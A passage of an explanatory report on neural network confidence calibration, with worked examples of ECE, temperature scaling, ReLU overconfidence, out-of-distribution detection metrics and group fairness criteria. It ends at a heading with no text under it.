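# Calibration of neural network confidence for out-of-distribution detection and its role in fairness

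## What do calibration, out-of-distribution detection and group fairness mean?

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes, such as photographs into kinds of animal or medical scans into healthy and diseased. Many classifiers are neural networks, which learn to sort from labelled examples. With each answer, the network gives a number between 0 and 1 that looks like the probability that the answer is right. A network is calibrated if these numbers match how often its answers are right. If a calibrated network gives 100 answers at 0.8, about 80 of them are correct.

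Papers on calibration sometimes claim that it also helps a network flag inputs unlike anything in its training data (out-of-distribution detection) and makes the network fairer to different groups of people. Whether either claim is true depends on what the terms mean and how researchers measure them. The main measures are simple enough to work out by hand.

### From a photograph to a confidence

Take a network that tells cats, dogs and horses apart, and give it a photograph of a cat. Its last layer produces one raw number per class. These numbers are the logits; suppose they are 2 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for horse. Logits can be negative and need not add up to anything in particular, so the network passes them through the softmax function, which exponentiates each logit and divides the result by the total:

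softmax(z)ₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00, and dividing each by their total, 11.11, gives outputs of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The predicted class is the one with the largest output, here cat, and the confidence is that output, 0.67. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) uses "confidence" in this sense, and much later work follows it.

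Softmax turns any set of logits into positive numbers that sum to 1, but those numbers aren't necessarily the right probabilities. Doubling the logits from 2, 1 and 0 to 4, 2 and 0 leaves the predicted class as cat but raises the confidence from 0.67 to 0.87. Only a comparison with the true labels can show which figure is better. Temperature scaling, a popular fix for miscalibrated networks, adjusts confidence in the same way, by dividing all the logits by one number fitted on held-out data.

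### Calibration, and why its usual measure is slippery

Guo and colleagues define perfect calibration as

P(Ŷ = Y | P̂ = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1,

where Ŷ is the predicted class, Y the true class and P̂ the confidence. In words: among all the predictions with confidence p, a share p are correct. The probability runs over inputs and labels from one particular distribution, and this is easy to read past. A single prediction is right or wrong and cannot be calibrated. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in the lecture notes *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, stresses that one can measure calibration only over a whole dataset. So "this network is calibrated" is shorthand for "this network is calibrated on inputs like these", and the same network may be well calibrated on one collection of photographs and badly off on another.

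Few predictions share exactly the same confidence, which makes the definition impossible to check directly on a finite sample. The standard workaround is to group predictions into bins of similar confidence. Expected calibration error, or ECE, is the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, averaged over the bins with each bin weighted by its size:

ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) × |accuracy(Bₘ) − confidence(Bₘ)|

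Suppose the animal network makes twelve predictions, and someone cuts the scale from 0 to 1 into five equal bins. The two lowest bins turn out to be empty. The other three look like this:

| Bin | Confidences | Correct | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.45, 0.50, 0.55 | 2 of 3 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.65, 0.69, 0.71, 0.75 | 3 of 4 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.05 |
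| 0.8 to 1.0 | 0.85, 0.88, 0.90, 0.92, 0.95 | 4 of 5 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 |

The ECE is 3/12 × 0.17 + 4/12 × 0.05 + 5/12 × 0.10 = 0.10. The network is overconfident in the top bin, where its confidence exceeds its accuracy, and underconfident in the other two.

Changing the bins changes the ECE, even when the predictions stay the same. With a single bin, average confidence is 0.73 and accuracy is 0.75, so the ECE drops to 0.02 because overconfidence at high confidence and underconfidence at lower confidence offset each other. With a hundred bins, every prediction has its own bin, where accuracy can only be 0 or 1. If the three mistakes are the predictions at 0.50, 0.71 and 0.90, the ECE rises to 0.37.

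Even a perfectly calibrated network with these twelve confidences could not have scored below 0.10. Five predictions with an average confidence of 0.90 can be right four times or five times, so the gap in the top bin is at least 0.10, and the other two bins have the same limitation. *V-ECE* (2026) explains that noise in the bins inflates the estimate, so even a perfectly calibrated model gets a positive ECE. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) proves, for a squared version of the measure, that this bias becomes negligible only when there are few bins compared with samples. However, errors inside wide bins can cancel, which makes binned error a weaker test of calibration than the definition it approximates.

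Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, prefer to read the E in ECE as "estimated" rather than "expected", which seems wise. Valdenegro-Toro mentions a common rule of thumb, to use about as many bins as the square root of the number of predictions, but adds that no single number is best. Test sets in research usually hold thousands of images, so the problem is much milder than with twelve. Still, a small difference in ECE between two networks means little unless the bins and the sample size match.

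A low ECE also doesn't guarantee that a network's confidence helps distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Valdenegro-Toro points out that constant confidence can be perfectly calibrated. For example, a network that is right 75% of the time and gives every answer a confidence of 0.75 is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for telling which answers are right.

### Inputs from outside the training distribution

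When Guo and colleagues fit their corrections, they make the usual machine learning assumption that the training, validation and test data all come from the same distribution. Inputs from that distribution are in-distribution. For the animal network, these are new photographs of cats, dogs and horses taken in much the same conditions as the training photographs. All other inputs are out-of-distribution (OOD), and there are two main ways an input can be OOD.

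Under semantic shift, the input belongs to a class the network never learned. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) gives the example of a system that encounters a bicycle for the first time. The animal network would still classify a bicycle as a cat, dog or horse, so its accuracy on such inputs is always zero. But its confidence cannot fall below one third, because the largest of three numbers that sum to 1 is at least one third.

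Under covariate shift, the inputs change but the rule linking inputs to labels does not. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes a vision model that learned from daytime images and then has to work at night. A cat at night is still a cat, so the model may well classify it correctly, though probably less often than by day. Usage varies, and Valdenegro-Toro treats new classes as a possible case of covariate shift. This report separates the two because a network is certain to be wrong about a class it never learned but may still be right about a known class under covariate shift, and that difference matters a great deal for confidence.

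Most detection research aims to detect semantic shift. According to the survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021), this is because people generally want a classifier to cope with covariate shift, for example by recognising a cat photographed at night rather than rejecting the image. The survey allows exceptions for high-risk work such as medical imaging, where a cautious operator may want predictions only on inputs that closely match the training data. It also distinguishes detection from calibration, which it describes as concerning the likelihood of being correct on in-distribution data only.

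### Measuring a detector

An OOD detector gives each input a score, accepts inputs that score above a threshold as familiar, and flags the rest. The score can be any number computed from the input, and the simplest choice is the network's confidence. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) uses a detector of this form, and two of the measures it reports have become routine.

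Suppose twenty in-distribution photographs get these confidences:

0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.96, 0.95, 0.94, 0.93, 0.92, 0.91, 0.90, 0.88, 0.86, 0.84, 0.82, 0.78, 0.74, 0.70, 0.66, 0.58, 0.42

and five photographs of bicycles get these:

0.89, 0.72, 0.60, 0.50, 0.35

*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) describes AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, as the probability that a randomly chosen in-distribution input scores higher than a randomly chosen OOD input. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. With twenty familiar photographs and five bicycles, there are 100 pairs. The bicycle at 0.89 scores below ten of the familiar photographs, the one at 0.72 below sixteen, and the remaining three below eighteen, nineteen and twenty. In total, 83 of the 100 pairs are in the right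 order, so the AUROC is 0.83.

FPR95 evaluates the detector at a single threshold instead of averaging over all thresholds. It is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts when the threshold is set to accept 95% of in-distribution inputs, so lower is better. Accepting nineteen of the twenty photographs requires a threshold just under 0.58. Three of the five bicycles score higher than that, so FPR95 is 0.60.

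This detector has a fairly high AUROC of 0.83, yet it would let through most of the bicycles. The same thing happens in real experiments. Liang and colleagues used plain confidence to separate CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, from pictures of scenes in another dataset. One of their networks reached an AUROC of 94.8% but still accepted 39.3% of the scene pictures at the 95% setting.

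AUROC and FPR95 depend only on the order of the scores. Squaring all twenty-five confidences preserves that order, so it changes neither measure. But ECE depends on the values themselves, so squaring would usually change it.

Hendrycks and Gimpel also distinguish OOD detection from a related task, now often called failure prediction, which uses confidence to tell a classifier's wrong predictions from its right ones. AUROC can evaluate this task too, with correct predictions in place of in-distribution inputs. The two tasks overlap under semantic shift, where every OOD prediction is wrong. They differ on an in-distribution but blurry photo of a cat that the network mistakes for a dog, and on an OOD photo of a cat at night that it classifies correctly.

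### Two groups of people

Questions of fairness usually arise when a model makes predictions about people. Often there are only two classes, people who have some property and people who don't. The relevant number is then the score, the estimated probability that the person has the property. A score of 0.2 for a disease means the model predicts "healthy" with a confidence of 0.8.

Suppose a disease test gives each person a score of either 0.7 or 0.2, and a clinic flags everyone who scores 0.7 for treatment. Two groups of 100 people take the test.

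| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50 of 100 ill (0.50) | 40 of 100 ill (0.40) |
| Score 0.7, flagged | 50 people, 40 ill | 50 people, 30 ill |
| Score 0.2, not flagged | 50 people, 10 ill | 50 people, 10 ill |
| False-positive rate | 10 of 50 healthy (0.20) | 20 of 60 healthy (0.33) |
| False-negative rate | 10 of 50 ill (0.20) | 10 of 40 ill (0.25) |

The base rate is the share of a group for whom the predicted outcome is true. The false-positive rate is the share of healthy people whom the clinic flags by mistake, and the false-negative rate is the share of ill people whom it misses. (In OOD detection a "false positive" is an unfamiliar input that the detector accepts as familiar. The arithmetic is the same, but the error is of another kind.)

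Researchers have defined several formal criteria for treating groups alike, and two of them matter most for the link with calibration. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) defines the first, calibration within groups, which requires that in each group a share v of the people with score v have the property being predicted. The disease test fails this criterion because, at a score of 0.7, 80% of the people in group 1 are ill but only 60% of those in group 2. The test still looks perfectly calibrated when the groups are pooled, since 70 of the 100 people at 0.7 are ill, and 20 of the 100 at 0.2.

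The other criterion, equalized odds, requires false-positive rates and false-negative rates to each be equal across groups. *On Fairness and Calibration* (Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues, 2017) extends it to models that output probabilities. The disease test also fails this criterion, because the clinic wrongly flags a third of the healthy people in group 2 but only a fifth of those in group 1.

### Where the two claims come from

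Karandikar, Cain and colleagues (2021), mostly researchers at Google, cite both supposed benefits in one sentence of their introduction to *Soft Calibration Objectives for Neural Networks*, writing that calibration "has also been shown to be useful for improving model fairness" and for detecting out-of-distribution data. The paper introduces a smoothed version of ECE that training can reduce directly. Training cannot do this with standard ECE because sorting predictions into hard bins gives a network no gradient to learn from.

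They cite Pleiss and colleagues on fairness, who study a tension between calibration and equal error rates. They cite three papers on detection. In *Estimating Uncertainty Online Against an Adversary*, Kuleshov and Ermon (2017) study how to keep probabilities calibrated on unfamiliar input when the true labels arrive afterwards. In *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks*, DeVries and Taylor (2018) train a network to produce a separate confidence output. The third paper is *Calibrating Deep Neural Network Classifiers on Out-of-Distribution Datasets*, by Shao, Yang and Ren (2020).

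Karandikar and colleagues are more careful at the end of their paper than in its introduction. They note that a model with better overall calibration may not be better calibrated for every group, and they suggest applying their method to each protected group separately.

Still, the sentence contains two testable claims. One is that better calibration makes a network better at detecting OOD inputs, which should raise AUROC or lower FPR95. The other is that better calibration makes a model fairer, as measured by calibration within groups, equalized odds or some other stated criterion. Both claims leave out which inputs and which people the calibration holds for. This matters because a model can be calibrated overall but not within groups, like the disease test, which was calibrated over all 200 people but off by ten points in each group at a score of 0.7.

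## Why are neural networks overconfident, even on inputs unlike their training data?

Much of today's research on calibration goes back to a 2017 paper in which Guo and colleagues reported that the best neural networks of the time were highly overconfident. This surprised them because work from 2005 had found that neural networks usually gave well-calibrated probabilities on two-class problems.

Their clearest comparison uses CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. LeNet, a five-layer network from the 1990s, had an average confidence close to its accuracy. A ResNet with 110 layers was more accurate, but its confidence ran well ahead of its accuracy. They measured ECE with 15 bins on this and other collections of images and texts, before and after temperature scaling. Some of the results:

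| Test data | Network | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | LeNet, 5 layers | 4.85% | 2.02% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet, 110 layers | 16.53% | 1.26% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet, 110 layers | 4.60% | 0.83% |
| ImageNet (photographs, 1,000 classes) | ResNet, 152 layers | 5.48% | 1.86% |
| 20 News (articles by topic) | Averaging network, 3 layers | 8.02% | 4.11% |
| Reuters (articles by topic) | Averaging network, 3 layers | 0.85% | 0.91% |

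Guo and colleagues looked for causes by changing one factor at a time. Making a network deeper or wider raised its expected calibration error (ECE), even when it reduced the number of mistakes. ECE also rose when they added batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network to speed up training, or weakened weight decay, a penalty on large weights. They don't claim to have shown causation, but the results for size and weight decay suggest that a large network with little penalty on its weights keeps growing more confident after the increase is no longer justified.

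### How training keeps raising confidence

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce a loss. For classifiers, the loss is usually cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives to the true class. For the cat photograph with logits 2, 1 and 0, the loss is 0.41. Doubling the logits makes the network more confident and cuts the loss to 0.14, even though the answer was already right.

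If the photograph actually showed a dog, doubling the logits would raise the loss from 1.41 to 2.14, so mistakes during training limit the network's confidence. But late in training, a large network makes almost no mistakes on its training images, so larger logits keep lowering the training loss. The network still makes mistakes on new images, now with high confidence.

Guo and colleagues saw this in a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100. Partway through training, the loss on test images began to rise while the error rate fell from 29% to 27%. The network's probability estimates were getting worse even as it picked the correct class more often.

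*Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) divides cross-entropy into calibration error, which the best possible correction of the network's outputs would remove, and refinement error, which would remain. In a small ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, the two errors reached their lowest points at different times, so stopping at the lowest total loss minimized neither. The paper recommends training until refinement error is lowest and then correcting calibration.

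They also note that models trained in a single pass over a very large dataset are often well calibrated without any correction, while repeated passes over a smaller dataset tend to make models overconfident again. This fits the explanation above, because every example in a single pass is new, so confident mistakes keep adding to the loss.

### Temperature scaling

The usual repair is temperature scaling, which works as follows:

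1. Train the network as usual, then freeze its weights.
2. Run it on labelled examples that it did not train on, and save the logits.
3. Find the number T that gives the lowest average cross-entropy on these examples when it divides all the logits. This is the same as maximising the log-likelihood of the true labels.
4. From then on, divide the logits of every new input by that T before the softmax.

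Suppose the animal network gives logits of 4, 2 and 0 to each of 100 held-out photographs. Its top class is right for 67 of them, its second for 24 and its third for 9. With T = 1, the confidence is 0.87 and the average loss is 0.98. With T = 2, the confidence is 0.67 and the loss is 0.83, and with T = 4, the confidence is 0.51 and the loss is 0.89. The loss is lowest when T is about 2, where the confidence matches the accuracy of 67%. Real photographs all get different logits, but the same T is used for all of them.

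Dividing the logits by a positive number keeps them in the same order, so the predicted class and the accuracy don't change. It can change which of two inputs gets the higher confidence, though, which matters for detection. Guo and colleagues also tried a more flexible method, matrix scaling, which multiplies the logits by a matrix of fitted numbers and adds a constant to each. With 100 classes, they had to fit about 10,000 numbers on 5,000 held-out images. Matrix scaling raised the ECE of the 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100 above its uncorrected level, to 25.49%.

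In *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, Mattei and Loureiro (2026) trace the method back to a test of calibration that the statistician David Cox proposed in 1958. They prove that the loss in step 3 is a convex function of 1/T, so a computer can easily find the minimum, and that there is only one minimum if the network makes at least one mistake on the held-out examples. If the network makes none, the loss keeps falling as T shrinks towards zero, which would push every confidence to 1. A network can easily avoid mistakes by luck when the held-out set is small, and a simple safeguard is to forbid any T below 1.

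They also show that raising T always spreads the probabilities more evenly over the classes, and that temperature scaling is the only linear adjustment of the logits that never changes a predicted class. Any more flexible method must therefore be nonlinear or may change some predictions. These results don't guarantee calibration on other kinds of input, because T depends on the held-out examples.

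### How well calibrated are newer models?

*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga et al., 2021) tested 180 image classifiers and found that the trend of 2017 had not continued. Some of the most accurate models on ImageNet were also among the best calibrated, notably the Vision Transformer (ViT) and MLP-Mixer, which don't use convolutions (sliding filters) as a ResNet does. Within most families, larger models were still slightly worse calibrated, but the effect was small. A large ViT had an ECE 0.007 higher than a small one, while its error rate was 11.8% instead of 19.4%. The amount of pretraining data hardly mattered either. One ResNet-based model had an ECE of about 0.018 after temperature scaling, whether it was pretrained on 1.3 million or 300 million images. Minderer and colleagues suspect that architecture matters more.

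More recent image models are often underconfident instead. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found this on ImageNet for three of them, ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT. ConvNeXt was right 86.2% of the time but had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.094, compared with 0.038 for a less accurate ViT. Temperature scaling reduced ConvNeXt's ECE to 0.016 and the ViT's to 0.021.

Label smoothing is a plausible cause, though Hekler and colleagues did not test the causes. It moves a little of the target probability from the true class to the others during training, so confidence close to 1 no longer gives the lowest loss. The only model family in Minderer and colleagues' study that used it was also strongly underconfident. But the ImageNet results don't carry over to every field. On four sets of medical images, Hekler and colleagues found that convolutional networks were better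 calibrated than transformers.

Calibration results vary widely for models that combine images and text. CLIP, which was trained to match pictures with captions, can classify photographs without further training by comparing them with class names. *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports an average ECE of 4.43% for CLIP over 11 datasets, and *Bridging the Confidence Gap* (2026) reports 5.38% for a smaller version. Prompt tuning, which uses labelled examples to learn the text that goes with the class names, often made CLIP's calibration worse, with an average ECE as high as 12.45%.

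*Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 2,000 questions about photographs. The model answered 55.6% correctly, but its average confidence was 0.999. Part of this overconfidence may come from how the researchers combined word probabilities into one confidence score for each short answer.

Researchers often can't see a language model's logits, so they ask the model how confident it is. Its stated confidence may not match its internal probabilities, so results from this method aren't directly comparable with the ECE of an image classifier. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan et al., 2026) tested 11 models, whose stated confidence averaged 88% while 79% of their answers were right. The models were overconfident on hard questions and often underconfident on easy ones. When asked to guess a person's age at death to within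 a year, they stated an average confidence of 34.2%, but the true chance of success was 9.6%.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, scored 15 models by the average squared gap between stated probability and outcome, known as the Brier score. Someone who guesses at random among four options and states 25% each time would score 0.1875, and lower is better. The best models scored 0.103 and the worst 0.367, and five of the 15 did worse than the guesser. The Brier score also rewards accuracy, so it isn't a pure measure of calibration.

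The largest gap between confidence and accuracy comes from research mathematics. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose open conjectures it rated at least 50% likely to be within its reach. On the 87 that counted, its average stated probability was 0.617, but it solved only nine (10.3%). Choosing problems by high ratings favours those the model overrates, which probably widened the gap. Although the ratings were far too high, they were still useful for ranking problems, with an AUROC of 0.714 for separating solved from unsolved ones.

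### What happens far from the training data

Most of these measurements use fairly ordinary test questions and images. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that one common type of network becomes overconfident on inputs far from the training data in almost every direction.

In a ReLU network, each hidden unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs that sum if it is positive, or 0 otherwise. The network therefore divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions. Within each region, the same units have positive outputs, so every logit is an affine function of the input (a linear function plus a constant).

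Now take any input x and multiply it by a growing number α, which moves it outward along a straight ray. The regions are convex, so a ray that leaves one never returns to it. Since there are finitely many regions, the ray must eventually enter one and stay there. From then on the logit of class k is

fₖ(αx) = α(vₖ · x) + aₖ

where vₖ and aₖ are fixed. The class with the largest vₖ · x pulls ahead of all the others, by a margin that grows in proportion to α. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so confidence approaches 1. The proof requires that no two classes share the same vₖ within a region, which Hein and colleagues consider a very weak condition. The only exceptions are directions in which two classes tie exactly for the largest value.

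For a two-class example, take a network that tells cats from dogs by weight alone. It has two hidden units, max(0, w − 8) and max(0, 8 − w), where w is the weight in kilograms. The dog logit is 0.2 times the first and the cat logit 0.2 times the second. Above 8 kg the cat logit is 0, so with temperature T

confidence in "dog" = 1 / (1 + exp(−0.2(w − 8) / T))

| Animal | T = 1 | T = 2 | T = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
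| Small dog, 10 kg | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| Large dog, 30 kg | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| Pig, 100 kg | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| Horse, 500 kg | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The network gives the horse a higher probability of being a dog than it gives either real dog. Dividing the logits by a fixed T only raises the weight at which confidence passes 0.99, from 31 kg when T is 1 to 54 kg when T is 2 and 238 kg when T is 10. With T = 10, confidence for a large dog is too low to be of much use, but the horse still gets almost 1.

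Hein and colleagues also prove that radial basis function networks, whose units respond only near stored training examples, give nearly equal probabilities to all classes far from the data, so softmax alone does not cause the overconfidence. A more elaborate measure of uncertainty does not necessarily help. *On Uncertainty In Natural Language Processing* (2024) proves that several other measures, including some that combine many ReLU networks, also converge to fixed values far from the training data.

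The theorem doesn't cover every modern network. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) points out that it doesn't automatically extend to smoother alternatives to ReLU, although the outputs of a test network using one of them, GELU, also grew without limit in both directions. Transformers use layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network to a standard size. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (2025) argues that a single such step is enough to keep outputs stable far from the training data. Stable outputs keep confidence from reaching 1, but confidence can still be much too high.

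Pixel values run only from 0 to 1, which limits how far an image can be scaled up. Hein and colleagues tested how much this limit reduces overconfidence. They multiplied images of random noise by a growing number until a network reached 99.9% confidence, which typically took a factor of 8.1 for a CIFAR-10 network. They then forced the pixels back into the valid range, and 99.9% of the images still got a confidence above 95%. Training the network to be unsure about noise reduced that share to 3.4%.

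On real photographs the problem was milder. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network had an average confidence of 0.95 on CIFAR-10 test images, 0.80 on pictures of house numbers and 0.74 on pictures of classrooms. All its answers on the last two were wrong, so a calibrated confidence would have been close to 0. But its average confidence was still lower on the unfamiliar pictures, and a detector can use that difference.

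## Why should calibrated confidence reveal out-of-distribution inputs?

DeVries and Taylor note that people are generally less confident in their decisions in unfamiliar situations. They conclude that a model with well-calibrated confidence "should also be able to identify out-of-distribution examples".

Recent work still relies on the idea that a well-calibrated predictor should be more uncertain on OOD inputs than on in-distribution ones. *Foundations of Reliable Inference* (2026) calls this the "underlying principle" of detection by confidence. Valdenegro-Toro writes that useful calibrated confidence lets a model output "I do not know" instead of a wrong answer.

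For semantic shift, the argument has four steps:

1. A calibrated network's confidence matches its chance of being right.
2. On an input from a class it never learned, its chance of being right is zero.
3. Its confidence on such inputs is therefore low.
4. Its confidence on familiar inputs is high, so a threshold can separate the two.

Step 2 holds for semantic shift but not for covariate shift. If the animal network correctly classifies 90% of both day and night photographs, its calibrated confidence averages 0.90 on both, so low confidence won't identify the night photographs.

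The first problem is in step 1, because calibration holds only for a particular distribution. Step 3 follows only if that distribution includes the unfamiliar inputs, and even then only in a weaker form. Step 4 doesn't follow from calibration, because a calibrated network should have low confidence on familiar inputs that are hard to classify.

### What calibration on mixed inputs would guarantee

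Suppose the animal network is calibrated over all the inputs it receives in use, including some bicycles. *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes this situation as a mixture of two distributions, one of familiar inputs and one of inputs from unseen classes.

Among all inputs with confidence c, let u be the share from unseen classes and a the network's accuracy on the rest. Accuracy on the unseen classes is zero, so calibration on the mixture requires

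c = (1 − u) × a + u × 0

Since a cannot exceed 1, it follows that

u ≤ 1 − c

At most 5% of the inputs with a confidence of 0.95 can be bicycles, and at most 40% of those with a confidence of 0.60. The share reaches this limit only if the network classifies every animal at that confidence correctly. If it classifies 97% of the animals at 0.95 correctly, only about 2% of the inputs at that confidence can be bicycles. Similarly, if a detector accepts every input with a confidence of at least t, at most a share 1 − t of the accepted inputs can come from unseen classes.

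The claim is true to the extent that calibration limits the share of accepted inputs that are bicycles. But FPR95 measures the share of bicycles that the detector accepts, which can be very different. Suppose a threshold of 0.95 accepts 855 of 900 animal photographs, or 95% of them. Calibration then allows up to 45 bicycles to pass as well, because they would make up 5% of the 900 accepted inputs. If 100 bicycles arrive, the detector must reject at least 55, but if only 40 arrive, it can accept them all. The guarantee therefore constrains detection least when unfamiliar inputs are rare.

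### Calibration on familiar inputs alone

Even this limited guarantee is usually unavailable, because researchers normally measure and correct calibration on in-distribution data. For example, a network might classify 900 animal photographs, giving 600 of them a confidence of 0.95 and the other 300 a confidence of 0.80. If it gets 570 of the first group and 240 of the second right, its accuracy equals its confidence in both groups, so the ECE is 0.

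Now add 100 bicycles and suppose the network gives them all a confidence of 0.95. Of the 700 inputs now at 0.95, 14% are bicycles, but calibration on the mixture would allow at most 5%. Accuracy at that confidence is 570 out of 700, or 81%. The usual ECE is still 0 because the bicycles aren't in the test set.

The network could give the bicycles other confidences without changing its in-distribution calibration:

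| Confidence on all 100 bicycles | ECE on the 900 animals | ECE on all 1,000 inputs | AUROC for detecting bicycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0 | 0.040 | 1.00 |
| 0.80 | 0 | 0.080 | 0.83 |
| 0.95 | 0 | 0.095 | 0.33 |

The AUROC counts a tie as half a correct pair. A model that is perfectly calibrated on the animals can detect out-of-distribution inputs perfectly or do worse than guessing. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) also found little to no correlation between ECE and detection performance among real networks with more elaborate training.

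Some papers avoid the gap by changing the definition of calibration. *Calibrated Language Model Fine-Tuning for In- and Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020) uses the ordinary definition for in-distribution data but adds that a well-calibrated model should be highly uncertain on OOD data. This makes DeVries and Taylor's claim true almost by definition, but it gives no reason to expect that lowering the usual ECE will also make a network uncertain about bicycles.

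### Why a perfect classifier can still miss them

A better classifier would not necessarily close the gap. Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023), in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, point out that softmax outputs estimate the probability of each class on the training distribution, where every input belongs to a known class. Detection needs the probabilities on the mixture. For a known class k and an input x, the two are related by

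P(k | x, known class) = P(k | x) / (1 − P(unseen class | x))

Dividing by the last term makes the probabilities of the known classes sum to 1 again, which can turn a small probability into a high confidence. Suppose a blurry photograph has a 90% chance of showing a bicycle, a 9% chance of showing a cat, and a 0.5% chance each of showing a dog or a horse. A classifier with the exact probabilities for the three animals would divide each by their sum, 0.10, and report "cat" with a confidence of 0.90. Suppose a second photograph certainly shows one of these animals and has a 60% chance of showing a cat. The classifier would report "cat" with a confidence of 0.60, so a detector that flags low confidence would flag this photograph before the one that probably shows a bicycle.

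This classifier is perfectly calibrated on animals, since its outputs are the true probabilities of each animal given that the photograph shows an animal. Narasimhan and colleagues give a starker case, in which all the known classes are equally likely. With three animals, the confidence is one third whether the chance of a bicycle is 1% or 99%, so it carries no information about bicycles.

They also show that the best detector in this setting rejects an input when its confidence is *above* a threshold, the opposite of the usual rule. But the threshold varies from input to input and depends on the probabilities on the mixture, which the classifier doesn't have, so this doesn't make high confidence a warning sign in general.

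Zhu and colleagues compare the best possible rules for two tasks. To catch mistakes on familiar inputs, a system should reject inputs whose most likely class has a low probability. To catch OOD inputs, it should reject those that are much more common in the unfamiliar distribution than in the familiar one. The two rules agree on some inputs but not others. In the earlier example of a network that tells cats from dogs by weight, a detector based on confidence would catch an unfamiliar animal of about 8 kg, because a cat or a dog could weigh that much, but it would miss the horse.

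*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu et al., 2025) describes the same problem as a confusion between uncertainty about the label and uncertainty about whether the input is OOD. Some ImageNet photographs show several objects that each have a valid label. A calibrated network should be unsure how to label them, even though they come from the training distribution. Detectors based on a network's logits distinguished these photographs from OOD images with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Conversely, the networks were no more uncertain about OOD images of striped textures than about ordinary ImageNet photographs.

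Bayesian methods and ensembles might improve detection by measuring how much many plausible versions of a network disagree, which reflects how much the training data leaves open. Li and colleagues argue that this disagreement fades as familiar training data accumulates, even though an unseen class such as bicycles remains just as unfamiliar. In a small test with airplanes, dogs and trucks as the known classes, detection with one such method got worse as the training set grew.

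### Calibration on the mixture is not enough

Suppose we calibrate the network on the mixture of 900 animals and 100 bicycles. The network is right on 810 of the 1,000 inputs, so a constant confidence of 0.81 is perfectly calibrated. It also satisfies the bound, since 10% of the inputs are bicycles and the bound allows up to 19%. But the detector gives every input the same score, so its AUROC is 0.5.

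The problem can also arise when inputs get different confidences. In the example where all the bicycles got 0.95, accuracy at that confidence fell to 0.81. Replacing 0.95 with 0.81 and leaving 0.80 alone makes the network calibrated on the mixture, but the order of the inputs doesn't change, so the AUROC is still 0.33.

*Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (Hebbalaguppe, Shastry and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example from medicine. Suppose a classifier's "malignant" answers are right 70% of the time and its "benign" answers 80% of the time. Giving every malignant answer a confidence of 0.7 and every benign answer 0.8 yields good calibration scores, but a correct malignant answer then gets the same confidence as a false alarm. A scan of something the classifier never learned would also get either 0.7 or 0.8.

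Calibration on the mixture is also hard to achieve in practice. Zhu and colleagues treat the share of OOD inputs as unknown and assume that OOD examples are unavailable during training. But the correct confidence for the same photograph of a cat depends on that share. If the inputs given 0.95 confidence included 10 bicycles instead of 100, accuracy among them would be 93%, and with 300 it would be 63%.

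With K classes, softmax confidence can't fall below 1/K, so a softmax network can never be calibrated on unseen-class inputs alone, where every prediction is wrong. On a mixture of familiar and unseen classes, it can be calibrated only if some familiar inputs get the same confidence as the unseen ones. If the animal network gave 100 bicycles the lowest possible confidence, one third, it would also have to give that confidence to at least 50 animals that it classified correctly. A network calibrated on the mixture therefore couldn't use confidence to separate animals from bicycles perfectly.

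With 1,000 classes the minimum confidence is 0.001, so this conflict almost disappears. However, confidence reaches that minimum only when all classes get equal probability, and Hendrycks and Gimpel note that softmax seldom produces this on OOD inputs. They found that confidence on these inputs still tends to be lower than on correct predictions, but this is an observation about trained networks and doesn't follow from calibration.

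### Good detection doesn't need calibration

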